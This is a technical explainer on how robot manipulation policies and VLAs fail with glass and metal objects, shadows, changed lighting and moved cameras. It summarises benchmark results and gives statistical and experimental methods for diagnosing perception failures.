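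Each surface of ordinary glass reflects about 4% of the light that strikes it head-on. Light from behind an empty tumbler crosses four surfaces on its way to the camera, and about 85% of it gets through. The middle of the tumbler therefore has almost the same colour and texture as its background, so its appearance changes when someone swaps the tablecloth. Near the rim and the sides, light meets the glass at a shallow angle and more of it reflects. This produces the thin bright and dark lines that help people see a glass.

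Glass also bends light (refraction), which shifts the apparent position of whatever lies behind it. The shift is small for an empty vessel. Through a wall 3 millimetres thick, seen at 45 degrees, the background appears to move by about 1 millimetre. Water makes the shift much larger. A full glass 7 centimetres wide acts as a lens that swaps left and right for objects well behind it. Seen from above, water 9 centimetres deep looks less than 7 centimetres deep, so the bottom of the glass appears about 2 centimetres too high.

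Polished metal usually has a clearer outline than glass, but it has few marks, such as scratches or printed labels, that stay in place when the camera moves. Its highlights slide across the surface. On a steel mug 8 centimetres wide, the highlight from a distant lamp is an image of the lamp about 2 centimetres behind the surface, or half the mug's radius. A stereo camera that matches the highlight in its two pictures will place that part of the mug about 2 centimetres too far away.

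The two materials also cause different errors in software that reconstructs objects from photographs. *3DReflecNet* (2026) presents a dataset of shiny, clear and plain objects and compares reconstructions across 48 combinations of material properties. Metal caused large errors in individual pixels. Transparency worsened every quality measure. The measure of visible differences worsened most, with a median error of 0.08 for clear objects and 0.05 for opaque ones.

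In *VLMaterial* (2026), three VLMs each identified the category of all 41 everyday objects, but the material of only 31 (Gemini 3 Pro), 30 (GPT-5) and 28 (Qwen3-VL). They often mistook metal objects for ceramic, plastic or mirror glass because of reflections. A clear plastic cup was identified as glass in all 100 queries, so repeating the query would not have exposed the error. A robot can likewise detect a cup on a table but misjudge where the cup's surface is.

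### Hanging plastic, steel and glass mugs

*StereoPolicy* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm on picking up a mug and hanging it on a rack, using one plastic, one steel and one glass mug. The study compared seven kinds of visual input, with 20 trials for each combination of input and mug. Two stereo cameras, one beside the robot and one on its wrist, supplied the images. Some inputs were point clouds, which are sets of 3D points computed from a depth image.

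| Visual input | Plastic | Steel | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images, one lens per camera | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Colour images from both lenses, simply joined | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Colour plus depth map | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Colour features placed in 3D using depth | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Point cloud, PointNet encoder | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Point cloud, DP3 encoder | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Stereo pairs, matched inside the policy | 15 | 13 | 3 |
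| All inputs, out of 140 | 77 | 57 | 5 |

These are all diffusion policies, smaller networks without a pretrained language model, so the table contains no VLA. Han and colleagues trained them from scratch on 200 demonstrations per task. The policies tested on glass had therefore been trained on glass, and unfamiliarity with the material can't explain their results.

The clearest result is in the bottom row, where success fell from 55% with plastic to 41% with steel and 4% with glass. Steel scored below plastic with every input, which suggests that the steel mug was harder for the policy, though much less so than the glass one. However, the three mugs may also differ in weight, handle and slipperiness.

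The glass mug was sometimes entirely missing from the depth images, even while the gripper held it in the air. The stereo policy doesn't use depth images. It compares features from the left and right pictures and learns from the demonstrations which differences matter for the movement. It still failed in 17 of 20 trials with glass. Han and colleagues attribute this to refraction and faint edges, especially at the thin rim and the handle, which make it hard to match points between the two pictures.

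A simulator that supplies perfect depth can hide this problem. With perfect depth on a simulated tool-hanging task, the policy that places colour features in 3D reached 92%, against 96% for stereo. To test a depth-based policy on simulated glass, a tester first has to add the sensor's errors to the depth images.

### How much 20 trials can tell

Three successes with stereo against one with colour images may look like a threefold gain. To judge it, one needs the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced each count. The textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare successes. For 1 of 20 it runs from −5% to 15%, and for 0 of 20 it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both faults:

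[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n the number of trials, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
| 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |
| 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% |
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |

The intervals for 1 of 20 and 3 of 20 successes overlap almost entirely. If the two policies were equally good and had four successes between them, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would occur about 60% of the time, so the experiment does not establish that stereo matching helps with glass.

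The number of trials needed for each policy is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 5% and 15%, n is about 140, or seven times as many trials as Han and colleagues ran.

The same data do support the conclusion that, with colour images, glass was harder than plastic. Successes fell from 12 to 1, a drop that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. There is also fair evidence that sensor depth reduced success on glass. The four inputs that use it had no successes in 80 trials, while the three that use only pictures had 5 in 60. If depth made no difference, a split like this would have a probability of about 1%. This grouping was chosen after seeing the results, so it deserves some extra caution.

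Across all five tabletop tasks, including those with a banana and a slice of toast, stereo succeeded in 59 of 100 trials and single-lens colour in 43. This is reasonable evidence that stereo works better in general.

### What the VLA tests add

Han and colleagues also added their stereo module to two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, but did not test these on the glass mug. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks with 300 demonstrations each, the module raised π0.5's average success rate from 70.3% to 74.4% and GR00T's from 64.3% to 67.5%. Feeding in the second image without the module added a point or less. The gains are modest, and they don't show whether the module helps with clear objects in particular.

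In *GuidedVLA*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the VLA π0 on three tasks with glass laboratory beakers, using a two-armed robot with multi-fingered hands. They trained the model on about 50 demonstrations per task. The robot had to set a beaker into a heating mantle (a heater with a hollow for the vessel), put small beakers inside a large one, and place a mesh and then a beaker on an iron stand. It succeeded in 12, 12 and 13 of 20 trials, respectively.

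Their failure analysis describes several distinct errors:

- The hand closed on empty space near a clear beaker. Jia and colleagues call this a "phantom grasp", but they describe no aiming at a reflection, so it is an empty grasp caused by spatial mislocalization.
- The hand missed a beaker that had bright highlights on it.
- The beaker's rim struck the edge of the heating mantle, because the policy misjudged the clearance.
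- A small beaker hit another beaker on the way into the large one.
- The arm collided with the ring of the iron stand.
- The hand let go before the load was stable. This looks like an error of timing, and probably has little to do with the glass.

Jia and colleagues attribute the empty grasps to refraction and highlights. That is plausible, but they illustrate the failures with single episodes and do not count them by type. The same policy also closed on empty space beside a strawberry, which is neither clear nor shiny. They did not test an opaque beaker for comparison. π0 succeeded in 37 of 60 trials with beakers and 30 of 60 trials on three household tasks with another robot. Because the tasks and robots differ, comparing the two results does not show how much the glass affected success.

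The results for the guided version of π0 are ambiguous in the same way. Jia and colleagues trained parts of its action module to focus on the target object, use depth features predicted from the colour image, and track the stage of the task. Successes with beakers rose from 37 to 48 of 60, but successes on the household tasks also rose, from 30 to 43, so the improvement was probably general.

### When point clouds work on glass

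The results in *TransDex* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) appear to contradict the mug experiment, because a policy using point clouds beat one using colour images on clear objects. The robot hand poured water from a glass, shook a flask and turned a glass cup with its fingertips. On the turning task in front of cluttered backgrounds, the TransDex policy succeeded in 70% of attempts, while 3DTacDex, an earlier policy that uses colour images and touch, failed every time. Li and colleagues explain that the outline of a clear object is easy to confuse with a busy background.

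The two policies differ in more than their input, though. Li and colleagues also built a version of 3DTacDex that uses point clouds instead of images, and it scored only 20% on the turning task with a plain background. Point clouds alone therefore probably account for little of the 70%. Both studies also tested DP3, which uses point clouds without touch, and their results agree fairly well. DP3 never hung the glass mug, and it averaged 20% on Li and colleagues' three tasks.

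TransDex did much better on those tasks, averaging 83% success, because its fingers carry arrays of touch sensors. Whenever a sensor cell registers a force, the software calculates that cell's position from the joint angles and adds it to the point cloud. The cloud then includes points on the glass surface that don't depend on light. Without touch, average success fell to 7%.

Li and colleagues also trained the network that reads the point cloud before training it on any task. In a simulator, they placed vessels in a robot hand, added noise to the points, deleted large patches, and trained the network to judge which positions in space belonged to the object. In simulated tests, the network could still recover a vessel's shape with 70% of the regions missing. Without this preparation, average success was 23%. Han and colleagues trained their point-cloud policies only on the task demonstrations,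 without touch points or practice at filling gaps. Increasing the number of points from 4,096 to 10,000 with the same cameras did not help.

Touch is not sufficient either, because it can correct a grasp only after the fingers reach the object. 3D-ViTac, another method that adds touch points to the point cloud, failed every attempt in Li and colleagues' tests because the hand approached the vessels but never made proper contact. Vision may hardly matter once the fingers reach the object. A policy in *Why Look at It at All?* (2026) that uses only fingertip forces and joint positions grasped a wine glass in every trial.

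Better depth estimates can also help. *DeLTa* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested a modular system in which a VLM plans the steps, other software estimates each object's position and orientation, and a motion planner computes the path. They ran it with raw depth from a stereo camera and with depth from FoundationStereo, a pretrained network that matches the camera's two images.

| Task, 10 trials each | Raw sensor depth | Estimated stereo depth |
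|---|---|---|
| Take an object from a tight shelf | 6 | 10 |
| Mix liquids of a given colour | 3 | 8 |
| Line up groceries on a shelf | 2 | 7 |

The improvement from 11 to 25 successes in 30 trials is too large to be due to chance, although some of the objects were opaque. When Han and colleagues fed FoundationStereo's depth to a diffusion policy on a real robot, the policy put a banana in a container in only 1 of 20 trials, compared with 16 for their stereo policy. Computing the depth took so long that the robot acted on old images. DeLTa estimates depth before it starts a movement, so a delay affects it less. A tester should therefore time the whole system as well as check the quality of its depth images.

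### Why the test needs a working baseline

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tested seven VLAs, including two versions of GR00T N1.6, on 68 simulated pick-and-place scenes. Some scenes had transparent objects, and others had poor light, clutter or nothing unusual. All seven models scored 0%. Kim reports that Octo-Small, a model with 27 million parameters, scored 0 of 3 with transparent objects and 0 of 7 with standard ones.

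The model did no better with ordinary objects than with glass, so the 0 of 3 result doesn't show that glass caused the failures. With so few trials, the success rates are also very uncertain. The upper limit of the Wilson interval is 56% for 0 of 3 and 35% for 0 of 7.

Transparency did not cause the zeros. One version of GR00T N1.6 had scored 97.65% on LIBERO, a benchmark that runs in a different simulator, before it failed all 68 of Kim's scenes. Kim attributes the failures to differences in how the two simulators draw images and compute contact, and rules out a software fault because a scripted controller completed every scene. The controller's success shows that the tasks are physically possible, but the controller doesn't need camera images, so its success can't rule out a wrong camera view or a wrong scale in the conversion of the models' outputs into movements. A few trials with an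 object and scene from the policy's own training data would be a better check.

### A test that changes only the material

The best-controlled comparison is between painted and unpainted vessels from the same production batch. Paint can separate the effects of transparency from those of gloss. *TransGraspNet* (2026) describes a similar method for collecting training data, coating clear laboratory vessels with an opaque layer so that a depth camera can record their true shape.

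| Vessel | Transparent? | Shiny? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear glass | Yes | Yes |
| Same glass, painted on the inside | No | Yes |
| Same glass, matte paint on the outside | No | No |
| Polished steel cup | No | Yes |
| Same steel cup, matte paint on the outside | No | No |

The drop in performance from the matte glass to the inside-painted one measures the effect of gloss, and the drop from there to the clear glass measures the effect of transparency. The difference between the two steel cups measures the effect of polish.

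1. Use a light, ordinary colour of paint. Black can absorb the infrared light that some depth cameras need, and an odd colour may confuse the policy for reasons of its own.
2. Check that paint has not changed the grip. Program the arm to lift each vessel 20 times from a measured position, without using the policy. If the matte vessels slip less than the shiny ones, put rubber pads on the gripper and repeat the check.
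3. Keep the vessels empty, or fill them all identically. In *Morphometric Imitation* (2026), a robot picked up wine glasses in 28 of 30 trials although the depth sensor recorded nothing of the glass. It did record the ping-pong balls in the bowl. Test water separately, because a full glass bends light far more than an empty one.
4. Fix the lamps, the cameras and everything that could show up as a reflection, including people. The shape of an object and the light on it both affect how shiny it looks, and *AppCon-Bench* (2026), a test of how people and VLMs judge gloss and metal, varies each of them separately from the material. Run the whole comparison once on a plain tablecloth and once on a patterned one, since clear glass takes its appearance from the background.
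5. Run the matte vessels first. If the policy succeeds in fewer than about 60% of those trials, pick an easier task or find the fault before testing the shiny and clear ones.
6. Mark the starting positions and mix the order of the trials as in the mirror test. About 20 trials per vessel are enough to detect a fall from 60% to 20%. A fall from 60% to 40% takes about 95. Also count the positions where only one vessel of a pair failed. If 12 fail only with clear glass and 2 only with painted glass, chance alone would produce so uneven a split about 1% of the time.
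7. Record where the fingers close relative to the vessel, and whether the failure came while reaching, lifting or placing. Fingers that repeatedly close short of the clear glass, but not of its painted twin, point to a perceptual grounding error. A vessel that slips out of a well-placed grasp points to the grip.
8. Report the raw counts with Wilson intervals for each vessel and background.

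## Testing a policy with shadows, changed light and moved cameras

Most policies can pick up a wooden block, which is neither clear nor shiny, but they may miss it after someone switches on a desk lamp or bumps the camera stand. New light changes the brightness and colour of the pixels, while a moved camera changes which pixel shows which spot on the table. Either change can make a policy misjudge where the block is. It can also cause a different fault, in which the image is so unlike the training images that the policy's movements stop making sense.

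### What a shadow hides and what it reveals

In a single image, a shadow can look like a dark object, such as a mat, or like a hole in the table. Its border can look like the edge of the table or of a step. A policy might therefore try to pick up the shadow, steer around it or stop short of it.

A shadow can also blend with the object that casts it. If a dark mug 8 centimetres wide casts an equally dark shadow that extends 8 centimetres to its right, the two form a dark shape 16 centimetres wide, with its middle at the mug's right-hand edge. A policy that aims for the middle of this shape will miss the centre of the mug by 4 centimetres.

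Shadows also carry useful information about height. If the light comes from an angle e above the horizontal, an object at height h casts its shadow at a distance

s = h / tan e

from the spot directly beneath it. With the lamp at 45 degrees, a mug held 5 centimetres above the table has its shadow 5 centimetres to the side. The gap shrinks as the arm lowers the mug, and closes when the mug touches the table. This can help a policy without depth measurements, because a mug in the air can otherwise look like a larger mug standing further back. The policy needs the direction of the light to turn the gap into centimetres, but not to notice contact.

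### ShadowBench

*Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada et al., 2026) tests whether VLMs can use shadows in this way. Its benchmark, ShadowBench, starts from pairs of photographs of a scene, one empty and one with an object added. Software compares each pair pixel by pixel to measure how much the shadow darkens each spot, then stores the object and its shadow as separate layers. Pasting these layers back onto the empty scene gives three versions: one with the correct shadow, one with no shadow, and one with the object and shadow mirrored left to right, so that the shadow doesn't match the light in the rest of the scene.

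The version with no shadow is the only one that changes just the shadow. The mirrored version also flips the object, including its bright and dark sides. To check whether this flip affected the scores, Morita and colleagues used an image editor to redraw some shadows in the wrong direction without changing the object. On the 98 edits that looked clean, the open models averaged 52.3%, close to their 51.4% on the mirrored images, so the flip probably does not explain their low scores.

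The benchmark has three tasks. In the reading task, the model identifies the direction of a visible shadow. In the inference task, it predicts the direction of a missing shadow from the rest of the scene. In the validity task, it identifies whether a shadow fits the scene, either from one image or by choosing between the correct and mirrored versions. The table shows some of the results for 458 scenes. A model that always gives the same answer scores at chance.

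| Model | Read, 2 directions | Read, 3 directions | Infer, 3 directions | Choose the valid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 50.0% | 33.3% | 28.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 69.7% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.0% | 86.8% | 42.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 88.1% | 81.7% | 46.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| People | 97.6% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 90.9% |
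| Chance | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Larger models were generally better at reading shadows, but size made little difference to the other tasks. Once the shadow was removed, 14 of the 19 open models gave the same direction for at least 80% of scenes. The scenes still contained enough information to infer the direction, because when each open VLM prompted an image generator to draw the missing shadow and then read the result, the average inference score rose from 35.6% to 58.9%.

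The models had roughly learned that objects cast shadows. The open models averaged 80% accuracy when choosing between an image with a correct shadow and one with none, although some of that may have come from picking the more complete picture.

ShadowBench tests VLMs on answering questions, without robots, and covers the direction of shadows rather than height. A policy could learn from demonstrations that the gap closes at contact without being able to identify where the light comes from. Still, the results give little reason to expect that pretraining on images and text teaches this skill, especially in small models. SmolVLA is less than a quarter the size of Qwen2-VL-2B, which scored at chance or below on every task in the table.

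### What a spotlight does to SmolVLA

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, shone a simulated spotlight on the scenes of the LIBERO benchmark, which groups its tasks into sets of ten called suites. They randomised the spotlight's colour, strength, height and beam width for each of 500 episodes per suite. They also searched 300 settings for the spotlight that most harmed the policy's performance.

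One SmolVLA model was trained on ordinary images and another on images with randomly altered colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The last column shows each model's success rate on grey images under ordinary light.

| Suite and training | Ordinary light | Random spotlight | Worst spotlight found | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, ordinary images | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
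| Spatial, altered images | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Object, ordinary images | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Object, altered images | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 90.5% |

Training on altered images almost completely removed the effect of the spotlight, but the model did equally well with grey images, which suggests it had learned to ignore colour. Watanabe and colleagues confirmed this on a real arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Under ordinary light, the model trained on ordinary images succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the one trained on altered images in 48.8%. In 90% of its failures, the second model picked the wrong colour. A third model, whose training images varied in everything except hue, succeeded in 95.0% of trials under ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight.

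With grey images, the first model scored 0.0% on the Spatial suite and the other model scored 80.1%. Grey images therefore contain enough information to do those tasks, and the first model failed because the images were unfamiliar. Many of its failures under the spotlight may have the same cause.

Watanabe and colleagues point out that their study does not isolate the effect of shadows. Their training images had no shadows, but every test had them, including the tests under ordinary light. SmolVLA therefore reached 81.2% with shadows it had never seen in training, but there is no score for the same scenes without shadows to show how much they lowered its score.

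### Shadows and light in other policies

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters the LIBERO scenes in seven ways, including the lighting. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the altered lighting to test CARROT, a policy designed to ignore overall brightness. CARROT makes eight copies of each image with the brightness shifted by different amounts, processes them with the same filters and keeps the strongest response at each location. If the whole image gets darker by one of these amounts, the copies only change order, so the output stays the same, provided no pixel reaches pure black.

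CARROT is a diffusion policy rather than a VLA. In LIBERO-Plus scenes with changed shadows, it succeeded in 69.1% of episodes, compared with 39.9% for an ordinary diffusion policy. Under unchanged lighting, CARROT scored 88.1% and the ordinary policy 87.3%. But one scene may change the shadows, the direction of the light and its strength at once. The scores for each kind of lighting change are almost identical, at about 40% for the ordinary policy and 70% for CARROT, so it is hard to tell from them how shadows in particular affect either policy.

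Both policies reduce each image to 32 points that mark where relevant features lie. In a second, more informative measurement, Yang and colleagues rendered the same scenes under two kinds of light and measured how far the points moved. They moved by an average of about 11% of the image's width in the ordinary policy and about 4.5% in CARROT. A change in light alone can therefore shift the positions that a policy works from, although these points do not necessarily lie on the target object.

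Yang and colleagues tested policies on a real arm before and after replacing the overhead lights with dimmer lamps at the sides. The ordinary policy's successes fell from 26 to 7 out of 30 trials, and CARROT's fell from 26 to 22. DP3, a point-cloud policy, stayed at 16 because its depth camera hardly depends on visible light. It mostly failed the two tasks that required telling colours apart.

VLAs differ widely in how well they handle changes in lighting. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searched for the position, width and strength of a light that would make LIBERO tasks fail. The table gives average failure rates over four suites.

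| Model | Unchanged light | Random light | Worst light found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 38.0% | 63.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 26.0% | 48.0% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 12.5% | 34.5% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |

π0.5 looks almost immune here, but the search excluded light strong or weak enough to over- or underexpose the image. Watanabe and colleagues' spotlight, which could also be coloured, cut π0.5's success at picking up a ball on a real arm from 77.5% to 25.0% of 40 trials. In *Eva-VLA*, rotating the objects did far more damage to π0.5 than light, with a worst-case failure rate of 86%. That search allowed any orientation, including a cup lying on its side, so some of the failures may come from harder grasps rather than from perception.

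### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

Besides the light, Fei and colleagues changed the following:

- **Camera:** They moved the fixed camera up to twice as far away, moved it around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. The wrist camera stayed as it was.
- **Starting pose:** The robot arm began with its joints at different angles.
- **Background:** The table and walls had new textures.
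- **Noise:** They added blur, fog or distortion to the images.
- **Layout:** They added objects to the scene or moved the target.
- **Instruction:** They reworded the instruction.

They tested ten VLAs, including three versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA. The three are the standard version, one without a wrist camera, and one trained on all four LIBERO suites together. The table shows success rates in per cent, rounded to whole numbers.

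| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 25 | 19 | 32 | 27 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 60 | 37 | 86 | 92 | 77 | 77 | 82 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95 | 17 | 44 | 68 | 93 | 51 | 72 | 73 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 98 | 58 | 31 | 92 | 84 | 76 | 73 | 84 |
| π0 | 94 | 16 | 7 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 70 | 61 |
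| π0-FAST | 86 | 66 | 25 | 73 | 68 | 76 | 70 | 63 |
| Nora | 88 | 4 | 41 | 31 | 51 | 18 | 64 | 67 |
| WorldVLA | 79 | 0 | 30 | 29 | 15 | 12 | 39 | 44 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 4 | 50 | 59 | 80 | 25 | 34 | 72 |
| RIPT-VLA | 98 | 58 | 37 | 88 | 90 | 74 | 77 | 80 |
| Average drop, in points | | 62 | 60 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 | 25 |

Moving the camera lowered the score by about twice as many points as changing the light, probably because the camera never moves in the training data. A policy can therefore learn that a cup at a certain pixel is always at a certain spot on the table. This stops being true when the camera moves, because the cup then appears at a different pixel, which doesn't happen when only the light changes.

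Wrist cameras help with changed light and moved cameras. When the fixed camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 60% with a wrist camera and 17% without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes.

The gap between the effects of camera and lighting changes also depends on how large a change the tester chooses, since 10 degrees of rotation and a red lamp have no common scale. Later tests still found that camera changes lower scores more. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the VLA GR00T N1.7 scored 63% with the smallest camera shift and 29% with the largest, but 61% to 67% at all three levels of brightness change.

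The scores near zero come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and more varied training can raise them. Fei and colleagues retrained the all-suites version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful episodes in altered scenes. On the final benchmark of 10,030 scenes, the retrained model scored 92.8% with moved cameras, up from 55.6%. Its score with new starting poses, which the training data did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

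This training seems to have helped mainly with scenes like those in the training data. The training and test camera angles differed by only 5 degrees. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which uses its own altered scenes, the version trained on LIBERO-Plus data averaged 59.2% and the version without that training averaged 59.3%. A high score on LIBERO-Plus is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work when the camera is in a new place.

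### How a two-degree turn becomes a missed grasp

Suppose a camera is 60 centimetres above a table and a glass stands 80 centimetres away along the table, so that the straight-line distance is 1 metre. Someone bumps the camera, which now points 2 degrees too far to the left. The glass appears further right in the image. A policy that still links each pixel to its old spot on the table will reach too far to the right by

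100 cm × tan 2° = 3.5 cm.

In an image 224 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, this is a shift of only 7 pixels, which a person glancing at the video could easily overlook.

A downward tilt causes a larger error. The line from the camera to the glass slopes down at 36.9 degrees. If the camera tips down by 2 degrees, the glass appears higher in the image, as if the line sloped down at 34.9 degrees. The policy then locates the glass at 60 / tan 34.9° = 86 centimetres along the table, 6 centimetres too far.

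| Camera turned by | Sideways error, turn to the left | Distance error, downward tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.7 cm | 3.0 cm |
| 2° | 3.5 cm | 6.1 cm |
| 5° | 8.7 cm | 16.5 cm |
| 10° | 17.6 cm | 38.4 cm |

A gripper that opens 8 centimetres has half a centimetre to spare on each side of a glass 7 centimetres wide. Turning the camera sideways by 0.3 degrees would use that up.

A policy will make these errors if it relies entirely on where things appear in the fixed camera's image. Many policies will do better, because the gripper appears in the same image and shifts along with the glass. A policy that steers by the gap between the gripper and the glass, or by the wrist camera, can correct itself as it approaches. Supplying the camera's parameters as numbers, as Zhou and colleagues did for GPT-6 Astra, makes the errors worse if nobody updates the numbers after the bump.

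Software can undo a pure rotation. If the camera turns about its lens, each image point x moves to

x′ ∼ K R K⁻¹ x,

where K is a matrix containing the focal length and the image centre, R is the rotation, and ∼ means equal up to scale. Distance does not appear in the formula, so the software can shift every pixel back without knowing the depth of the scene, and loses only a strip at the border. If the camera has also moved sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and this correction no longer works.

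### When the images go wrong during a run

The tests above make their changes before the robot starts, whereas *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) interferes with the images while the robot is moving. It tests three VLAs and three world action models in about 196,000 simulated episodes. In the stale-view condition, one of the two cameras delivers delayed, frozen or replayed images while the other stays up to date.

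| Model | Normal | One view stale | One view missing | Views contradict each other | Target masked | Gripper or contact area masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 24.0% | 29.3% | 54.5% | 91.3% | 16.2% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 27.0% | 28.2% | 51.5% | 81.0% | 71.6% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 20.5% | 22.7% | 59.2% | 93.4% | 47.5% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 17.0% | 10.1% | 63.6% | 93.4% | 69.4% |
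| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 34.5% | 21.0% | 70.1% | 84.7% | 70.4% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 16.6% | 18.0% | 58.4% | 93.4% | 69.1% |

A stale view hurt performance about as much as a missing one. Each stale image looks normal on its own, so unfamiliar colours or blur cannot explain these failures. The policy receives a clear picture of a scene that no longer exists, although the mismatch between the two cameras is also new to it. In 200 trials on a real arm with π0.5 and LaWAM, missing and contradictory views again seriously hurt performance, but the effect of stale images varied with the task and the model.

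Masking the target object barely lowered success, which could indicate a problem. A policy that grasps an object it cannot see may be going to the place where that object always stood in training. The masking condition also includes mild cases, where as little as a quarter of the object was covered or the mask was present for only part of the run.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies on eight tasks, with 22 changes made before a run and 20 made during one. The changes during a run lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average, and those made beforehand lowered it by 25 to 42 points, depending on the policy. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of episodes when the camera was moved before the start and in 60.8% when it was moved partway through. The later move may have done less harm because the robot had already seen part of the task from the usual viewpoint.

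On this benchmark, when the observations were changed before a run, OpenVLA-OFT scored lower with its wrist camera (46.3%) than without it (67.6%). The LIBERO-Plus result was the reverse, but LIBERO-Plus moves only the fixed camera, so the wrist images stay reliable. A tester should therefore disturb each camera in turn.

A good control for a change during a run is a second run that is identical up to the moment of the change. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes LIBERO-MAX, a benchmark that runs every case twice from the same starting state and random seed, once with an event and once without. In one of the benchmark's eight events, the camera moves and turns as the gripper nears the target.

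### Telling a misread scene from an unfamiliar image

The position where the gripper closes is more informative than the success rate, which can fall either because the policy misjudged an object's position or because it responded badly to a strange image. If the policy has misread the scene, the gripper should miss in a direction the tester can predict, and the error should reverse when the tester reverses the change. There is no reason to expect this pattern if the image is merely unfamiliar.

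| Change | Reversed change | Sign of a misread scene |
|---|---|---|
| Camera turned 2° to the left | Camera turned 2° to the right | The gripper closes to the right of the object, then to the left |
| Lamp on the left, shadow on the right | Lamp on the right, shadow on the left | The gripper closes on the shadow's side each time |
| Object moved left while one camera is frozen | Object moved right while the same camera is frozen | The gripper closes at the object's old position each time |

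If the camera test produces errors of 3.5 centimetres in each direction, the policy is relying fully on the fixed camera, as in the worked example. Smaller errors that still reverse direction between the two runs suggest it partly corrects itself. If the gripper wanders, hesitates or closes far from the table in both runs, the image is probably too unfamiliar for the policy to use.

This test needs far fewer trials than a comparison of success rates. If the closing position normally varies by about 1 centimetre from trial to trial, ten trials in each direction are enough to measure the difference between the two averages to within about 1 centimetre, and the predicted difference is 7 centimetres. The object should be one that the gripper can approach from above without knocking it over, and the gripper's positions should be logged as in the mirror test.

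A useful control for lighting tests changes the image without giving false cues about position, for example by making it grey or adding a uniform colour tint. If the policy also fails under this control, as SmolVLA did, its failures under a spotlight are only weak evidence of a problem with shadows. A second control uses soft, even light with the same average brightness as the spotlight, so that a distinct shadow is the main difference between the two conditions.

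Retraining is less useful for diagnosis. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) describes a method that adapts a policy to a new viewpoint or new lighting from one demonstration per task. If the policy succeeds again after this training, the cause of the original failure is still unclear, because the demonstration both makes the new images familiar and teaches the policy where things now appear in them.

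## Finding out whether perception caused a failure

When a gripper closes 4 centimetres from a glass, the policy may have misjudged where the glass is, or it may have repeated a movement from its training data that the image hardly influenced. A better depth sensor could fix the misjudgement but would do little about the repeated movement, so finding the cause first helps in choosing what to change.

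Broad failure labels don't help much in determining whether perception caused a failure. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), for example, uses the single label "state mismatch" for incorrect scene understanding, misread tasks and gaps between a policy's internal state and the scene. The five steps below test for more specific causes. Anyone who can rerun the policy can do steps 1 to 4, but step 5 needs access to the network's internal values.

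### Before the steps: find the error that mattered

A failed run often contains several errors, some of them harmless. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes a workable rule for identifying the one that caused the failure. Reviewers compare the expected result of each subtask with what happened and mark every mismatch. An error counts as recovered if the robot completes the affected subtask within its next three attempts. If the robot misses a grasp, succeeds on one of those attempts and then fails to place the object, reviewers attribute the failure to the placement.

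Testers who classify only the easy failures can misjudge which causes are most common. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), automatic rules classified only 38% of 8,470 failures by a VLA called G0.5. The rules attributed 45% of those to the "mind" side, which includes misremembering an item, and 32% to the "act" side. After a language model and human reviewers had classified the rest, the shares were 28% "mind" and 41% "act". A misremembered item is clear from the score records, but a clumsy movement is harder to identify from video.

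### Step 1: Remove or swap the target

One test is to remove the target object, leave everything else in place and run the policy again. If the gripper closes at the same spot as before, the image of the object did not determine where the gripper went.

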